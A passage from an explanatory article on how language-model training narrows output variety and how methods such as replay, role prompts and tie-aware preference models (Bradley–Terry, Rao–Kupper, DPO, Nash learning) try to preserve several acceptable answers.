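| 1.5B, TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 |

TAR restored about 59% of the lost equation variety in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one, without reducing average accuracy. At most 4% of the original model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely, even for problems that weren't in the training data.

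More variety doesn't always mean better training. When Li, Galhotra and Cardie replayed every stored solution, whether or not it had become less likely, the larger model's equation variety rose to 0.476, but its pass@1 fell to 38.5%. The model had stayed close to its starting point and learned little. Another method gave the smaller model an almost perfect equation variety of 0.987, but a pass@1 of only 5.3%.

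### Letting the prompt choose

A model can also keep several good answers by linking each one to a different instruction. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and trains six numbered roles to give different answers. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. Each role could have a single best answer even if the original prompt has many.

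For open-ended tasks, MoDA checks each answer against a quality threshold based on a reward model's scores for the original model's answers to the same prompt. An answer earns a reward for being different only if it reaches the threshold, and the size of the reward depends on how much the answer differs in meaning from the most similar answer by another role. Without the threshold, a model could earn the reward with strange or irrelevant text.

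The trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with about 18 before training. The table shows its results with and without a written reasoning stage. Variety is the average distance in meaning between answers on four open-ended benchmarks, and accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks.

| Qwen3-8B | Variety | General accuracy | GSM8K |
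|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, original | 0.164 | 62.9% | 84.5% |
| No reasoning, MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 86.7% |
| Reasoning, original | 0.174 | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| Reasoning, MoDA | 0.695 | 76.8% | 83.9% |

The paper claims that leaving out the role restores the model's standard behaviour. The accuracy tests did not include the role, yet GSM8K accuracy with reasoning fell by 6.4 percentage points. With reasoning, quality also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench, one of the open-ended benchmarks. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, variety barely changed without reasoning, and quality fell slightly.

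Huang, Xu and Li use named solution methods instead of numbered roles. In Mesh Learning, another language model generates several methods for each training problem. The model trains on all of them, and an extra term in the objective stops any one from dominating. After training, the model generates its own method. They report accuracy gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

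### When the loss matters

A user who asks once and needs one correct answer loses nothing if the model always gives the same correct answer. The pass/fail objective already measures what this user wants, so a method that trades single-attempt accuracy for variety makes the model worse for them.

Variety among correct answers to the same problem doesn't directly help repeated sampling either. If a model solves a problem with probability $P$, its pass@K on that problem is $1-(1-P)^K$, however many different solutions contribute to $P$. Lochab and colleagues nevertheless treat pass@K as a measure of how many distinct correct solutions a model covers. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@64 of 50% and the second nearly 100%. A fall in pass@K therefore means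 that success has become concentrated on fewer problems. Losing a method can cause this if other problems require it. In the experiments with TAR, however, ordinary GRPO reduced variety while pass@8 rose slightly.

Variety does help if a later requirement rules out some of the answers that passed. Suppose only one correct solution meets the new requirement. Eight attempts include it 83% of the time if its probability on each attempt is 20%, but only 8% of the time if that probability has fallen to 1%. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the model had given eight answers. Models trained with replay were more likely to have already given an answer that still worked.

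Further training with a new reward has the same problem, because it can't reinforce solutions the model no longer samples. A developer who plans to add a brevity reward later, for example, has a reason to preserve short correct solutions now.

Users making open-ended requests may want variety itself. Someone who asks for six research ideas gains little from six versions of the same one. But answers that pass a check aren't all equally useful, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a different solution can be riskier or more expensive even if it passes.

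## Human judgements that name no single best output

When no program can check an answer, developers usually show people two outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. But people may have no preference, disagree, or find the two outputs impossible to compare. The reward model can give both outputs the same score in all three cases, so the scores alone don't show which case applies.

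### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Lambert gives, each output has a hidden strength $e^{r}$, and a judge chooses each of two outputs in proportion to its strength:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one higher by 3 wins 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measurement.

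Two equally good outputs should each win half the time, but the preference model cannot represent the answer "no preference". Developers can drop such answers, pick a winner at random, or use a model that allows ties.

Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold $\kappa$. If $d=r_1-r_2$, their model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\kappa),\qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\kappa),$$

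and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\kappa=\log 3$, two equal outputs tie half the time. If the first output leads by 1, it wins about 48% of comparisons, loses 11% and ties the rest.

Suppose people behave this way and a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to plenty of data. If the developer picks random winners for the ties, the first output wins 68% of comparisons, and the fitted lead is 0.77 instead of 1. If the developer drops the ties, the first output wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted lead is 1.47. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) likewise finds that choosing randomly between tied responses distorts the learned strength of preference.

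Dropping ties isn't always harmful. In a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, the ratio of wins to losses is $e^d$, where $d$ is the difference in reward, as in Bradley–Terry, so the remaining comparisons still give that difference correctly. Whether dropping ties distorts the rewards therefore depends on how people decide to call a tie. But if people call a tie nearly every time they see a particular pair, dropping those answers leaves almost no data on it, and the reward model can end up giving the two outputs very different rewards.

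### What happened when ties went into the training data

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested this with DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences. They note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before using DPO. For translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair.

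The table shows how well the trained models recognised clear and tied pairs on new Chinese–English sentences, with $\beta=0.1$. The last column is the standard deviation of the difference in reward between two tied translations.

| Method and training pairs | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
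| DPO with Rao–Kupper ties, clear and tied | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A model trained with ordinary DPO only on pairs with a clear winner did not learn to recognise ties. It usually gave one of two tied translations a preference probability close to 100%.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. This is to be expected, because ordinary DPO treats the translation with the marginally higher score as a real winner. The versions that model ties performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues explain that if people choose each of two outputs half the time, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, so tied pairs hold the policy near its starting point.

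However, these ties came from programs. In the summarisation test, an earlier DPO model chose them by finding the smallest difference in reward. A person who answers "no preference" may mean something else. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines sites where users compare answers from two chatbots and 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw. Ignoring draws when updating the chatbots' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%, so a draw seems to be poor evidence that two chatbots are equally good. For example, a strong chatbot and a weak one can draw on an easy question, though their answers to that question may still be equally good.

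Later work on reward models still uses tie models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) adopts one for video generation because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave tied pairs sizeable differences in reward. Ties can also disappear before reward-model training if an AI judge labels the comparisons. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries and often missed ties that people had reported.

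### Familiar wording as a tie-breaker

When people do choose between two equally good answers, they may favour the more familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, meaning a model that has not yet had any training on preferences. If $u(y)$ is an output's true usefulness, the learned score is

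$$s(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also allow an error that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on the optimal policy.) Putting this score into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{[u(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)]/\beta}\;=\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

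For two equally useful outputs, the last factor cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is the reference ratio raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$.

In the earlier four-output example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are equal and $\beta=0.1$. A bias of $\alpha=0.1$ raises the power from 1 to 2, which increases A's share from 55% to 75% and reduces B's and C's from 22% to 12% each. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the power grows without limit, so the policy produces almost only the most likely of the equally useful outputs instead of keeping their reference proportions.

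*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. The estimate is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM.

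Familiar wording predicts higher ratings, but some of this effect could reflect a real difference in quality rather than bias. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may be easier to read.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For two answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. At $\beta=0.1$, this gives a power of 1.057, so an answer that was 2.5 times as likely as another becomes 2.6 times as likely. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7 and a ratio of about 460. The bias could still have that larger effect at $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting.

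Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several responses and their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one response at a time.

Much of that gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with single requests, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with a list that included probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better than asking for all the answers at once.

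### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank outputs A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so every output loses to another by two votes to one. If each annotator gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third, all three outputs get 6 points.

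The Bradley–Terry model also produces a tie here if the data contain each pair equally often. Each output wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other outputs and one third with the other, so the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts that each output in a pair wins 50% of the time. If the developer instead collects twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the fitted rewards rank A first and B last, even though people's preferences are the same.

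In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. They assume that no two outputs split the annotators evenly, but this result doesn't need the assumption. Without a cycle, any finite set of outputs can be ordered so that every majority winner comes before the output it beats, and a reward can rank them in that order.

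How often cycles arise depends on how people's rankings vary. Three outputs can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among these rankings produce a cycle. If three annotators each pick one of the six rankings at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of outputs grows, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 100% exponentially fast.

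A cycle among mediocre outputs doesn't matter if there is a Condorcet winner, an output that beats every other. With three annotators who rank at random, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ outputs, and with many annotators it falls almost as fast as $1/n$. Liu and colleagues extend these rates, up to logarithmic factors, to cases where some outputs are more popular than others, if the ratio between the largest and smallest popularity weights stays bounded.

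For three annotators whose weights differ by up to a factor of 10, the extension's upper bound on the probability of a winner falls below 100% only at about $10^{93}$ outputs, although simulations followed the predicted rate. The assumption of independent random rankings is a bigger limitation, because real preferences often have a structure that prevents cycles. Suppose that outputs differ only in length and each of an odd number of annotators prefers lengths closer to a personal ideal. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median annotator's favourite then beats every other output. The rates from Liu and colleagues come from probability models, so they don't measure how common cycles are in the preference data that developers collect.

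Even without a cycle, adding scores and counting majorities can pick different outputs. In an example adapted from the same paper, two annotators rank the outputs ABC and three rank them CAB. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A has the highest total score, with 12 points to C's 11.

### A mixture as the answer

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, compares policies directly instead of fitting a reward. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

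$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;P(p\succ q),$$

where $P(p\succ q)$ is the probability that people prefer an output from $p$ to one from $q$. In the three-way cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C. A policy that writes each output a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

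Liu and colleagues prove that always writing a single output is a solution if and only if that output is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise every solution is a mixture of at least three outputs. (They leave out the KL penalties that the method uses in practice.)

This theorem requires that no two outputs tie. Suppose A beats every other output, and then a paraphrase that ties with A is added. There is now no Condorcet winner, because neither version beats the other, but always writing A is still a solution, and so is any mixture of A and its paraphrase. Liu and colleagues argue that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. If an odd number of annotators must each give a strict ranking, they will always produce a majority for one of the two outputs, but when the outputs are equally good paraphrases, that majority may reflect only which wording is more familiar.

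The paper also presents mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences. That works when preferences form a cycle, but if 51% of people prefer A to B and those are the only outputs, the Nash solution always outputs A. A Bradley–Terry reward for the same preferences is only 0.04 higher for A than for B. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference ratio of A to B by about 1.5, which leaves B a substantial share. At $\beta=0.01$ the factor is about 55, and B nearly disappears.

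### Equal worth and worth that cannot be compared

If half of all judges choose output A and half choose output B, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposite preferences. The fitted rewards for A and B are equal in both cases. If users are indifferent, the developer can train the model to write either output, but if there are two camps, always writing A would disappoint half the users. Letting judges answer "no preference" helps separate the cases, because only indifferent judges should choose it often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that comparisons of two outputs can't identify the different types of annotator in a population, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more outputs.

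A "no preference" answer from one person is also ambiguous. Suppose somebody asks how to tell a friend that their business plan is bad, and can't choose between a blunt draft and a gentle one. The drafts may be equally good, or their merits may be too different to weigh against each other.

Philosophers distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option, a test that Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For example, someone could correct a clumsy sentence in the blunt draft, making it clearly better than before. If the two drafts were exactly equal, the corrected draft must now be better than the gentle one. If the person still can't choose, the original drafts were not exactly equal, although neither was better.

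The test can give the same result if the person can't perceive small differences. Suppose they notice only differences above 1, and the blunt, gentle and improved blunt drafts are worth 0, 0.8 and 1.5. They would notice the improvement but have no preference between the gentle draft and either blunt one, so a single scale of worth explains all three answers. A larger improvement can test this explanation. The gentle draft can be worth at most 1 more than the original blunt draft, so an improvement of more than 2 must make the blunt draft noticeably better than the gentle one. If the person still can't choose, no single scale with this threshold fits their judgements.

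Reward vectors behave similarly before anyone chooses weights. Suppose output A has rewards (0.9, 0.3) and output B has (0.3, 0.9), where the first reward is helpfulness. Both are Pareto-optimal. Raising A's helpfulness to 0.92 improves A, but it still isn't better than B on both rewards. With weights of 0.5 each, the original A and B both score 0.6, and the improved A scores 0.61. The weights make two outputs that couldn't be ranked equal, so even the smallest improvement to either one decides between them.

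### Whether one score is good enough

A language model has to write something, so training must favour some outputs over others even when people can't rank them. A single score makes this choice explicit and gives the policy gradient a direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that the Bradley–Terry model gives a simple loss function, though it doesn't capture every source of variation in preferences.

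A single score can also carry information about several qualities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one reward model to give both an overall score and separate scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They prove that under certain assumptions, including a positive correlation between the two kinds of judgement, the average attribute score is at least a fixed multiple of the overall score, minus a constant. In their experiments, policies trained on the overall score alone did about as well as policies trained on both kinds of score.

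This guarantee concerns only the average. Rewards of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) have the same average, so a high overall score doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one attribute. The overall score performed well partly because the model had also learned from separate attribute ratings. A model trained only on people's overall choices did worse when the prompts differed from its training data.

Xiong and Singh (2025) argue in *Projection Optimization* that people find it easier to compare two essays on novelty, clarity or correctness than to judge which is better overall. This supports collecting separate judgements, but somebody still has to combine them. Xiong and Singh let each group of users define a set of acceptable average rewards, then look for a policy that comes as close as possible to satisfying every group. Suppose one group wants the two rewards to average at least 0.55, and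 another wants each to be at least 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, always writing C satisfies both groups, as does writing A half the time and B the other half. Like a threshold rule, this approach can accept several policies without calling one best. As with MOPO's thresholds, the requirements apply to averages, so individual outputs can still fall short.

A single score is reasonable for choosing between paraphrases, where a wrong choice does little harm, but poor for choosing between the blunt and gentle drafts, because a tiny difference in the fitted rewards can decide which kind of advice every user gets. A developer who keeps the separate rewards, the "no preference" answers and a record of which annotator made each choice can look for cases like the second before training. In some of these cases, the model could offer both drafts or ask the user which they want.
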